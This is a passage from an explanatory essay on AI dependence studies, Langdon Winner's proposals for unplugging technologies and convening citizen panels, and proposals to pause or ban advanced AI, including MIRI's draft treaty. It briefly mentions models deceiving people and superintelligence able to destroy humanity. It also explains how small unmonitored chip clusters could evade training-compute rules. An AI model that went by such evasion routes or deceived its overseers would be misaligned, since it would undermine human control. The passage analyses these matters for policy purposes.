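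Judged by the practice sessions alone, both chatbots would have looked like a great success. Pupils who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This supports Winner's view that people cannot see their dependence on a system while it is running. The hint-giving chatbot used the same kind of model but left no measurable deficit, which suggests that the dependence comes more from the technology's design than from the technology itself.

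Adults can show a similar effect within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the answers, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. In a first experiment with 305 participants, those who lost the assistant solved 57 percent of these three problems and skipped 20 percent, while those who never had it solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

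That experiment was flawed because it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with an AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A repeat with 585 participants screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap between people who lost the AI and people who never had it, which measures the dependence created, shrank from 17 points to 6 (71 against 77 percent). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

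The harm seems to fall mostly on those who asked the assistant for answers, about 61 percent of its users in the repeat. Working alone afterwards, they solved 65 percent of the problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as those without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the answer-seekers may have been less interested in fractions to begin with. It is also doubtful that 15 minutes can make anyone dependent in Winner's sense. The comparison group had just worked through eleven problems by hand, practice that the answer-seekers had mostly skipped. Participants also lost no money by giving up, because their pay did not depend on correct answers.

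Removal can also reveal differences between people that a technology had hidden. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) had 1,174 adults do a business task with or without AI, then a part that everyone did without it. The AI helped all of them, and the less educated most. In the unassisted part, education still affected how well people did. An employer who saw only the assisted work could easily conclude that the gap in skill had closed.

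### Who agrees to go without?

The study that most resembles Winner's description is *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It asked eleven frequent users of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to do without them for four working days. The participants, recruited in South Korea, included students, a junior programmer, an English teacher and a DJ. Whenever they felt the urge to consult a chatbot, they were to describe the moment in a diary, at least five times a day. One broke the rules and the researchers dropped that person's data, but the other ten lasted the four days. That is a much better record than the Florida students had, although these participants received about $48 and had to give up much less.

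The participants noticed many of the routines that Winner wanted observers to look for. They underestimated how long their work would take. Choosing keywords for a search engine had once been ordinary but now felt laborious. Several had stopped asking other people for help because they didn't want to burden them, and some found people more helpful when they had no chatbot to ask. One participant, who usually had ChatGPT correct every English email to a professor, decided during the study that the English didn't have to be perfect. Others realised they had been handing over core tasks of their profession. A log of their chatbot use would have recorded how often they asked for help, but would hardly have shown which requests mattered to them.

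All ten also believed that AI had held back their skills. There is no record of what they could do before, so this remains an opinion, though one called himself a developer who could not even catch a bug.

The diaries also show people working around the experiment. One participant put tasks off, planning to start them after the study. Another would not have taken part if a coding assignment had fallen in those four days, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study was therefore most likely to miss the tasks for which people depended most on AI.

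In the first trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects between February and June 2025. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. A survey would therefore have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown, which is a good argument for sometimes taking the technology away.

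A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that with AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for programmers from the first trial and 4 percent less for newcomers, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without it. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

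METR concludes that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, because the people and tasks missing from the study were likely those that AI would have helped most. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which must have discouraged some people from taking part.

When METR first measured AI tools, they slowed down the programmers who used them. Within about a year, a growing share of programmers refused to give up such tools, even for pay and only half the time. Winner might call this dependence. METR attributes it mainly to better tools and programmers' higher expectations of them. The refusals can't settle which explanation is right, because people hold on to useful tools as well as addictive ones, and METR never measured how well these programmers worked before they had AI. The refusals do show that a withdrawal experiment gets harder to run as a technology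 spreads, because by the time everyone relies on it, the only volunteers may be the people who rely on it least.

### Days, weeks and years

When a government orders a technology removed, researchers can study the effects without recruiting volunteers. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. The authority acted out of concern for privacy, but its order also let economists compare Italy with its neighbours. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. The Italian users' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians made more use of tools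 for getting round internet blocks.

A year later, the same economists reached a different result. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and examined the week before the ban and the week or so after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' code. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones produced more and better code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) takes the novices' improvement as a sign that ChatGPT may have been making them worse at their work.

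That is possible, and it would fit the results from the Turkish school. But the novices had only a few days to improve, and GitHub records what people upload, which is only a rough measure of how well they work. Some Italians had also regained access to ChatGPT, so the ban only partly removed the tool. ChatGPT was just four months old at the time, so few programmers could have reorganized their work around it. The Italian results are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if programmers lost the much more capable tools they use now.

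The fall and recovery in the 2023 paper, if it was real, is a clear example of what a short removal measures. For the first few days people look for substitutes, change their plans and wait to see whether the technology will come back. Their p2 in that period differs from the one they would reach after a year, when they might have relearned old skills, hired help or moved to another tool. One participant in the Korean study similarly said that people would have talked to each other more if the removal had lasted a year instead of four days. A short removal can also understate the loss, because much that depends on the technology would eventually disappear without it but survives a brief absence, as hospitals that depend on ambulances would survive a month without them.

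Only lasting removals show long-run adjustment, and road removals are among the best documented. Some also come close to Winner's suggestion that society should decline to repair what breaks. In December 1973 a section of New York's elevated West Side Highway collapsed under a lorry carrying asphalt for its repair. The city closed much of the highway, later demolished it and eventually built an ordinary boulevard in its place.

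Engineers usually expect the traffic from a closed road to move to the streets nearby. In *Disappearing Traffic?* (2002), Cairns, Atkins and Goodwin checked this against more than 70 cases from eleven countries in which a road had lost some or all of its space for cars. Some of these changes were planned, such as bus lanes and pedestrian streets, and others followed earthquakes or bridge closures. In half of the cases, traffic fell by more than 11 percent on the altered road and the routes around it combined. The results varied widely, and in a few places traffic grew. Where it fell, some drivers changed their route, while others travelled at other times, took the bus, combined errands or went to nearer shops. Over the longer term, some changed where they lived or worked.

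The road had thus created part of the need for it, much as Winner's account of reverse adaptation would predict. Planners who had assumed that every journey was necessary were wrong about many of them. But the typical fall in traffic was 11 percent, so most of it stayed, and closing a road would not usually have led drivers to an entirely new way of living.

A traffic count also can't measure what the missing journeys were worth. A driver who stops crossing the city to a cheaper supermarket and one who stops visiting a sick parent both appear as one car fewer. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask the drivers, preferably using diaries started before the road closed.

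## What came of Winner's calls for citizens to deliberate on technology?

Winner's other remedy was for citizens to deliberate on a technology before it becomes part of their lives. This follows from his comparison of technologies with laws in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986). If a technical system binds people much as a law does, they should have a say in it, preferably while it is still a proposal. In the essay "Citizen Virtues in a Technological Order" (1992), he complained that modern politics gives citizens hardly any role or institution for this, and in 2003 he had a chance to ask Congress for one.

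### The 2003 testimony

On 9 April 2003 the US House Committee on Science held a hearing on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its members were considering a bill to fund research in the field. According to the official record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), Winner testified alongside the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the chemist Vicki Colvin, and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit devoted to advanced nanotechnology.

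Winner admitted that he knew too little to judge the predictions about nanotechnology, hopeful or grim, and doubted that anyone knew enough. He was more interested in who gets to define a new technology. Its promoters usually do, because they have the most to gain in the short run and speak first and loudest. People with doubts speak later, and by then the promoters are often calling the change inevitable. He quoted the motto of the 1933 World's Fair in Chicago, "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms." At the hearing itself, Peterson said that nanotechnology looked "inexorable" to her, and that law-abiding nations that delayed it would give up the lead to others. Representative Gil Gutknecht told the witnesses that it would go forward, whatever the Europeans thought.

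Winner also argued that promoters who shut the public out may regret it. The planners of American nuclear power avoided talking about what the plants would really cost, how safe they were and where the waste would go. When these problems surfaced in the 1970s and 1980s, public support collapsed and the country stopped building plants. More recently, he added, European countries had refused to buy genetically modified food from the United States.

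This was a shrewd argument to put to Congress, but it makes deliberation sound like a way to get technologies accepted. Kurzweil took it that way and said that people who understood politics and culture could help the benefits of nanotechnology arrive smoothly. A panel convened for that purpose would struggle to reject anything. Winner saw the same danger in professional ethicists and advised Congress not to pass a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He said that ethicists become too cozy with the researchers they study and rarely say "no".

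Winner wanted Congress to ask three questions about any proposed research. One was whether it sought to dominate nature or to work with it. Another was whether the means were driving the ends. Common sense, he said, tells people to work out what they need, debate their purposes and then choose the means. In his view, nanotechnologists had a powerful tool and were looking for uses for it, such as delivering drugs to particular cells or, given the size of the defence budget, making weapons. This is much the same complaint as reverse adaptation. Requiring researchers to settle the purpose first would be too strict a rule for all research, since scientists often find the best uses of a discovery long after making it. The rule is easier to defend for public budgets, and Winner mostly used it to ask why taxpayers should fund nanotechnology ahead of more urgent needs.

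Winner's remaining question was whether people could undo a technology's effects. He thought reversible effects were better, other things being equal, and he wanted researchers to test nanotechnology on a small scale before releasing anything. Kurzweil had compared self-replicating nanomachines to computer viruses, which defenders had so far managed to contain. Winner replied that viruses stay inside computers, whereas the new materials would enter human bodies and the biosphere. Reversibility also matters for his first remedy, because people can't disconnect a technology for a month if they can't remove it from the environment.

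He then asked Congress to set up small panels of "ordinary, disinterested citizens", chosen in much the same way as juries. They would read documents, hear researchers testify, listen to arguments from several sides, deliberate and write a report with policy advice. The National Science Foundation was already funding experiments of this kind. Winner suggested that the panels begin by asking whether military uses of nanotechnology would make people safer and whether industrial uses would create jobs or eliminate them.

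Both questions are sensible, but they start with the technology and its effects, as the cost-and-risk analysts Winner had criticised would, rather than with what the country needs. The comparison with juries also slightly overstates the panels' power, since a jury decides the case and these panels would only give advice.

Representative Dana Rohrabacher objected that panels would create more quagmires and give "a forum to the very nuts" who had obstructed technology in Europe. Winner replied that quagmires were probably inevitable, and that scientists and engineers can explain how a technology works but not what it will mean to the people who live with it. Rohrabacher also distrusted social scientists who claim to know what the public interest is. Winner said that was why he wanted ordinary people on the panels.

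A better answer to the worry about cranks is that a random draw would select them only as often as they occur in the population, whereas they tend to dominate public meetings because they are the people who turn up. Organisers could also reject people with a stake in the outcome, as courts do with jurors. But this would give the organisers some power over the result, and Rohrabacher might reasonably have asked who would choose the organisers.

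Representative Brad Sherman also asked each witness how many years nanotechnology would need to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human. Kurzweil said 26, Colvin 45 and Peterson 25 to 30. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never." He expected the public to be profoundly distressed when it heard of such plans, and wondered why public money should pay for a race of "post-humans". He added that this might need wider public debate, but did not say what should happen if a panel debated it and wanted the research to continue.

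### "As appropriate"

Congress took up the idea quickly. In a note of 9 May, which the newsletter NetFuture (2003) printed with his abridged testimony, Winner reported that "much to everybody's surprise" the panels were in the bill the House had just passed. That summer he heard that the Senate had cut them. In January 2004 he announced on his blog, Technopolis, that the final law had restored some of the language. He called it "one small step for American democracy" and believed it was something of a first in US lawmaking.

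The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 108–153* (2003), which President George W. Bush signed on 3 December of that year, requires the national nanotechnology programme to provide for public input through "regular and ongoing public discussions". These discussions are to use "mechanisms such as citizens' panels, consensus conferences, and educational events, as appropriate". A consensus conference is a Danish form of citizens' panel whose members try to agree on a set of recommendations.

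The discussions are therefore part of the programme, but the panels are only examples of how to hold them. An agency that ran educational events and never convened a panel could plausibly claim to have complied. The clause also does not require anyone to follow a panel's advice, or even reply to it. Richard Sclove, who founded the Loka Institute to promote citizen participation in technology policy, saw another way to weaken the clause. As Winner reported on Technopolis, Sclove pointed out that the National Institutes of Health already held what it called consensus conferences, which were nothing like the open Danish ones. Winner worried that officials would use the same name for consultations with experts and special interests.

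The same part of the law, in the US Code text on govinfo, lists the concerns that the programme must consider while nanotechnology is being developed, including its use in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The law also ordered the National Research Council to carry out a one-time study of responsible development, covering AI, self-replicating machines and the enhancement of human intelligence.

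This was early for a legislature to take superhuman AI seriously, but the clause covers AI only as something that nanotechnology might help to build. It gave the public no say over AI research in general. Officials are to consider the public's concerns *during* development, which assumes that development will continue. Fisher and Mahajan say the act contains "dueling technology policies", one to develop nanotechnology and bring it to market rapidly, the other to attend to what society might fear from it. The act authorised agency funding only to fiscal 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, although many other provisions have no end date.

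### Six panels in March 2008

The largest American test of the idea, the National Citizens' Technology Forum, took place in the last of those fiscal years. It brought together panels in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California for a month. Researchers from Arizona State University and North Carolina State University organised it, and the National Science Foundation paid for it. *National Citizens’ Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) reports 74 participants. A later evaluation, *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011), reports that the organisers selected 89 people, of whom 85 came to the first meeting and 73 completed questionnaires both before and after the forum.

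The subject was human enhancement, meaning the use of nanotechnology and related fields to improve healthy people's abilities. Participants first received a 61-page background document that included fictional scenes of the future, with inventions such as a chip that feeds information into its owner's brain at night and a sewer system that tracks people by their DNA. Each panel met for a weekend and then joined the other five for nine two-hour online sessions, where participants could question experts. Each panel then met for another weekend to write a report. Everyone who finished received $500.

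The panels were less like juries in how the organisers chose their members. The organisers advertised in newspapers and online, then picked from over 350 applicants, trying to match the population and excluding a few people with conflicts of interest. The panels matched the population fairly well on sex, race and age, but not on politics. Only 9 percent of the panellists were Republicans, against 27 percent of the country, because hardly any Republicans had applied.

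All six panels doubted that existing regulation was adequate and wanted the public to be better informed. Five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement, and five wanted fair access to any enhancements. The recommendations shared by at least half the panels did not include a halt.

The organisers' most quoted result is that the share of participants who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82 percent before the forum to 66 percent afterwards. A university news release was titled *Study shows increased education on nanotech, human enhancement increases public concerns*.

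Answers to another question give a different impression. This question also let participants say they had no opinion, and 55 percent did so before the forum but only 3 percent afterwards. The share who thought the benefits were greater doubled from 23 to 46 percent, while the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 6 to 28 percent. Among participants with an opinion, those seeing greater benefits fell from about 51 to 47 percent, and those seeing greater risks rose from about 13 to 29 percent. So the forum did make people more aware of risks, but its main effect was that more of them formed an opinion.

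The 82 percent is hard to reconcile with a majority who had no opinion. The organisers may have counted only those who gave an opinion, as they seem to have done for at least one other figure. They report that support for having medical insurers pay for enhancements fell from 74 to 55 percent. Cobb, who counts the undecided, reports that it fell only from 40 to 38 percent, while the share who wanted individuals to pay rose from 14 to 32 percent.

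Opinions on particular devices changed more clearly. Cobb asked about five hypothetical ones, and the participants turned against everything except the medical implant:

| Hypothetical device | Oppose, before → after | Support, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from brain to brain | 30% → 51% | 31% → 11% |
| Feeding information to people while they sleep | 27% → 40% | 37% → 26% |
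| Drugs that prevent prisoners from escaping | 41% → 51% | 34% → 26% |
| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 14% → 36% | 32% → 29% |
| Implants that detect disease early | 1% → 3% | 89% → 89% |

The participants also learned a good deal. On a test of six factual questions, their average rose from about 4 correct answers to 5.3. Cobb then rescored the test, adding points for confident correct answers and deducting points for confident mistakes. On that scale, from −6 to 12, the average rose from 3.7 to 9.0. But people's scores did not predict their opinions or how their opinions changed. Perhaps the questions covered the wrong facts, since knowing what nanoscience is does little to help someone decide whether they want a brain implant. Or perhaps people changed their minds because of values or other people's arguments.

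Critics of deliberation such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein fear that people in the minority give in to the majority. If this had happened, each panel's average opinion should have moved further towards the side it started on, and its members' opinions should have become more alike. On risks and benefits, Cobb found each effect in only one of the six panels. Changes in hopefulness fitted the critics' prediction somewhat better but were small. These results are reassuring, but the test was not very powerful because each comparison within a panel involved at most 14 people. Few participants had strong views at the outset, and Cobb warns that deliberation on a contested subject such as stem cells might have gone differently.

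The study also had no comparison group, so its results can't show that the participants learned because they deliberated. They might have learned as much from reading the 61 pages at home. Cobb calls such forums resource-intensive and sees no clear reason to prefer them to ways of informing people that use fewer resources until someone compares them. The obvious experiment would be to give everyone the document, have half of them deliberate, and question both halves afterwards.

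The forum's other weakness was that nobody in government had agreed to listen. In Denmark, the parliament's Board of Technology presented the panels' recommendations to parliament and the press. The American organisers promised only to spread the reports as widely as they could. *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* reports that recruiters told participants the aim was to make recommendations for policy makers, although the forum had no formal link to any. Researchers briefed the congressional nanotechnology caucus in March 2009, a year after the forum. The Colorado panellists wrote an open letter asking their representatives to listen.

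After the forum, participants felt more able to take part in politics but were slightly less inclined to believe that officials cared what they thought. The second change was less than a third of a point on a scale from 2 to 10, so it is weak evidence that the forum disillusioned them. Still, advocates of deliberation hope for the opposite effect.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had an office that could have received such reports, the Office of Technology Assessment. Winner (2021) recounts its history in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, his July 2020 Bernal Prize lecture. In 1969 the National Academies of Sciences and Engineering each published a report calling for organised study of how new technologies would affect society, and Congress created the office in 1972. With a small staff and a modest budget, it sponsored hundreds of studies on subjects such as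 computing, energy and transport.

Winner found the Office of Technology Assessment exciting but too technocratic. He and others, including Sclove's Loka Institute, urged it to involve ordinary citizens, but they had little success. The office had been set up to advise Congress, and it kept to that role.

Winner attended a couple of the office's meetings, including one in Washington on the privacy of data in government and corporate computers. Researchers took turns speaking at an inner rectangle of tables, while observers, many from firms with money at stake, sat in an outer rectangle and sometimes joined in. He remembers the observers' attitude as being that technology assessment was fine, but Congress should not contradict or limit the plans of money-making enterprises. These are one critic's recollections of a few days, so they are weak evidence about how the office reached its conclusions,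 but they do show that businesses took part in the meetings and citizens did not.

After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, the new Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, moved quickly to end the office's funding, and it closed in 1995. Winner concedes that the office never had much influence. He thinks Gingrich's party wanted to eliminate the idea it stood for, that the public might help steer technology. But a small office with little influence is also easy to cut from a budget, and he offers no evidence in the lecture to distinguish the two motives. Similar offices survived in several European countries, which Winner attributes to their stronger traditions of social democracy. He calls this a hypothesis, and testing it would require comparing the countries that kept such offices with those that didn't.

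He ended the lecture by proposing that the Democratic Party revive the office and add a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts. Members, perhaps selected at random, would do research and organise public debates on technological and social change.

Some features of this plan would have helped the 2008 forum. Random selection could reach people who never answer advertisements, as long as those selected agree to serve. A council tied to a district would also have an obvious person to report to, whereas the Colorado panellists had to arrange this themselves. The payments would be affordable. If each council had 12 members who received $500, as in 2008, one round of payments would cost about $2.6 million, plus staff and experts. The House's nanotechnology bill of 2003 authorised $2.36 billion over three years. But Winner gives the councils no powers, so representatives could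 easily ignore them.

A year later, in a postscript of July 2021, Winner wrote that his hopes seemed "more remote than ever". Joe Biden had won the presidency and was making sensible proposals, but Winner thought the Republicans had drifted into a "deranged zone" that ruled out ordinary negotiation. He blamed social media in particular for spreading conspiracy theories and hostility to science.

Whatever one thinks of his view of the Republicans, he had identified a real difficulty for the councils, whose members would have to hear the same witnesses and accept at least some of the same facts. The 2008 forum had too few Republicans to show whether Americans of both parties would do so. Councils drawn at random in all 435 districts would be a much harder test, with Republican majorities in many of them.

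### Deliberating and unplugging

In an essay responding to the Bernal lecture, Nordmann argues that public participation is not an end in itself and does not guarantee that an institution will learn anything. In his view, even a council that worked well might not teach its members much, because the jolt of epistemological Luddism has to come first.

Participants in the 2008 forum learned a lot without unplugging any technology, which counts against Nordmann if learning means acquiring facts. But he means a change in how people see the arrangements they live with, which a test of six factual questions would not detect. The forum's fictional scenes may even have provided the jolt needed for such a change, since the organisers meant them to make participants reflect, and Nordmann thinks a thought experiment is enough.

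Which remedy should come first depends on whether people already use the technology. In 2008 nobody could try giving up a brain chip, so the panels had to rely on documents, experts and imagination. When a technology is in daily use, a panel that only listens to witnesses may share their blind spots. Four weeks off Facebook made people value it less, so a panel on social media might well give different advice after a month without it. Organisers could test this by convening two panels and asking one to disconnect first.

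Unplugging also needs deliberation, and a citizens' panel could help with the problem of consent that Winner left open. For example, before a town closed a road for a month, a panel could advise on whether to do it and who would need an exemption. After the month, the panel could hear what had happened and recommend whether to reopen the road.

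## What do proposals to pause AI ask for?

Winner wanted people to disconnect technologies they were already using, whereas most proposals to halt AI would leave today's models running and stop or slow work on their successors. These proposals fall into three families. A *timed pause* ends after a set period. A *ban until conditions are met* has no set end date. *Pacing* slows development without stopping it.

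In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, called for a six-month pause. In October 2025 it called for a ban on *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for such a ban. US Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt data-centre building. Six months after proposing it, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI.

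Pacing gained support inside the industry in 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to do it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, then argued for it in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause first and a negotiated slowdown afterwards.

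| Proposal | What would stop or slow | When it starts | How long | Lifting condition | Use of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once | At least six months | None | Shared safety protocols |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No date given | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
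| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | When the treaty takes effect | Possibly decades | Proven safety methods, controls on misuse, a globally monitored project | Safety research and preparation for social effects |
| Sanders's data-centre bill, March 2026 | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | On enactment | Open-ended | New laws on safety, jobs and local effects | Lawmaking and quarterly reports |
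| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026: superintelligence | Development and deployment | On enactment | Permanent | None | International agreements |
| Sanders–Casar bill: advanced AI | Development of systems trained on 10²⁵ operations or more | On enactment | Open-ended | A staffed department with rules in place | Hiring and rule-making |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | If a slowdown becomes necessary | Not specified | Not specified | Tools for slowing down, built in advance |
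| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | Use of much stronger new models in AI research, among other things | After each such model | 60 to 90 days at first | The wait runs out | Safety research and public deliberation |
| AI Futures Project, December 2026 | AI research and development | As soon as possible | Until talks succeed or fail, then years of slowdown | High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely | Talks with China and safety research |

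The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps computers perform to train a model, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Limits on operations are popular because officials can estimate the number in advance from the chips used and how long they will run, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a trained model will be able to do.

### Six months in 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to the U.S. Senate bill, which quotes the letter at length, more than 1,000 business leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the companies did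 not agree to it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

During the six months, the labs and independent experts were supposed to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The signatories had also asked whether people should automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda. They didn't want "unelected tech leaders" to decide these questions. Safety protocols would not have answered these broader questions, which are close to Winner's about what part a technology should play in people's lives.

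The letter also set no condition for ending the pause. After six months, a company could have claimed to have done what the signatories asked, and a signatory who was still worried could have replied that they had asked for "at least" six months.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

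This is a good objection to pausing to research dangerous behaviour, but a weaker one to pausing to write standards, which does not require a dangerous model. It also implies, awkwardly, that the best time to pause is when models are already somewhat dangerous. Scher and colleagues reject waiting until then. Since nobody can predict when a model will acquire catastrophic abilities, they want to stop well before one does, even if that leaves less to study.

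### The 2025 statement

The Statement on Superintelligence is a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people had signed it by late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that it called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

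The signatories did not oppose AI in general. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems. It also lists concerns about superintelligence, from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to human extinction.

Because the text is so short, people who would disagree about a longer one can support it. But it doesn't define superintelligence, explain how to enforce the ban, or say how to test whether either condition has been met, all of which a lawmaker would need. Scientists would also have to agree that a system is safe before anyone was allowed to build it, so their evidence would have to come from weaker systems.

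The condition about public buy-in is more unusual. Under this statement, the public could reject superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. Later proposals mostly concern whether AI is safe and whether governments are ready for it.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under their fifteen-article draft treaty, the United States and China would lead, and other countries would join later. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

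Because nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the limits apply to training in general. New training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Companies could keep improving an existing model, but only with training runs of up to 10²³ operations. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues count among the near-frontier models of 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train comparable models the same way.

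Inspectors would look for violations by tracking chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Member countries would locate existing chips, track new ones, and move large groups of them into monitored facilities. The largest group allowed outside these facilities would have the computing power of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

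An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need two years at full speed, and longer in practice, to reach 10²⁴ operations, so secret training above the legal limit would be very slow. They would reach 10²² in about a week, so a small group of unmonitored chips could easily be used to evade the requirement to get approval for such runs.

This protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. To keep preventing the same abilities, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall at the same rate, to about five after one year, two after two years, and a fifth of a chip after four. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. So within about four years, inspectors would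 have to start monitoring home computers.

Scher and colleagues consider that unacceptable, and perhaps impossible, so they would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. They admit this is controversial and normally a bad idea. But anyone who wants a lasting ban on large training runs has to restrict such research, accept increasingly intrusive monitoring, or explain why progress in training methods will slow on its own.

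Research is harder to monitor than chips. Governments would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence services and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Monitored training runs could also be limited to methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Specialised uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would remain legal.

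The halt could last for decades. Its main purpose is to allow time for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so they prefer to plan for a long one that leaders could end early. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems, there is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A single, globally monitored project would then develop AI cautiously. Governments could add other conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power.

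This is the most detailed answer to the problem with the 2025 statement, because scientists could examine a record of solving problems in weaker systems. Such a record can't settle the matter, since methods that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. The treaty MIRI describes would also let members reconsider, through a review conference every three years and a right to leave with 12 months' notice.

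### The bills from Sanders

Sanders's data-centre bill would stop the construction and upgrading of the buildings that house AI chips. Companies could go on training and selling models with the computers they have. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that did the following:

- require the government to approve AI products before their release
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth it creates
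- keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment
- let affected communities reject a data centre
- deny data centres government subsidies and make sure they create union jobs

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so construction could not resume just because the other conditions were met. The halt seems designed mainly to put pressure on Congress and the industry. It would also produce some information, because the Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water and power use, noise, emissions and jobs created.

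The Sanders–Casar bill targets AI development directly, combining a permanent ban on superintelligence with an open-ended pause on advanced AI. Its penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justifies the pause partly by citing AI companies' earlier promises. For example, Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards.

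Unlike the 2025 statement and the draft treaty, the ban includes no conditions for lifting it. If scientists worked out how to build superintelligence safely, Congress would have to pass a new law before anyone in the United States could use that knowledge.

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model above that level. Sanders and Casar therefore set nearly the same threshold as the 2023 letter, but it would no longer stop models with the same abilities. If the number of operations needed for a given ability really falls to a third every year, developers in September 2026 could match GPT-4 with about a fiftieth of the operations it took in 2023. A model trained just below the threshold could be far more capable than GPT-4 and still be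 legal to develop.

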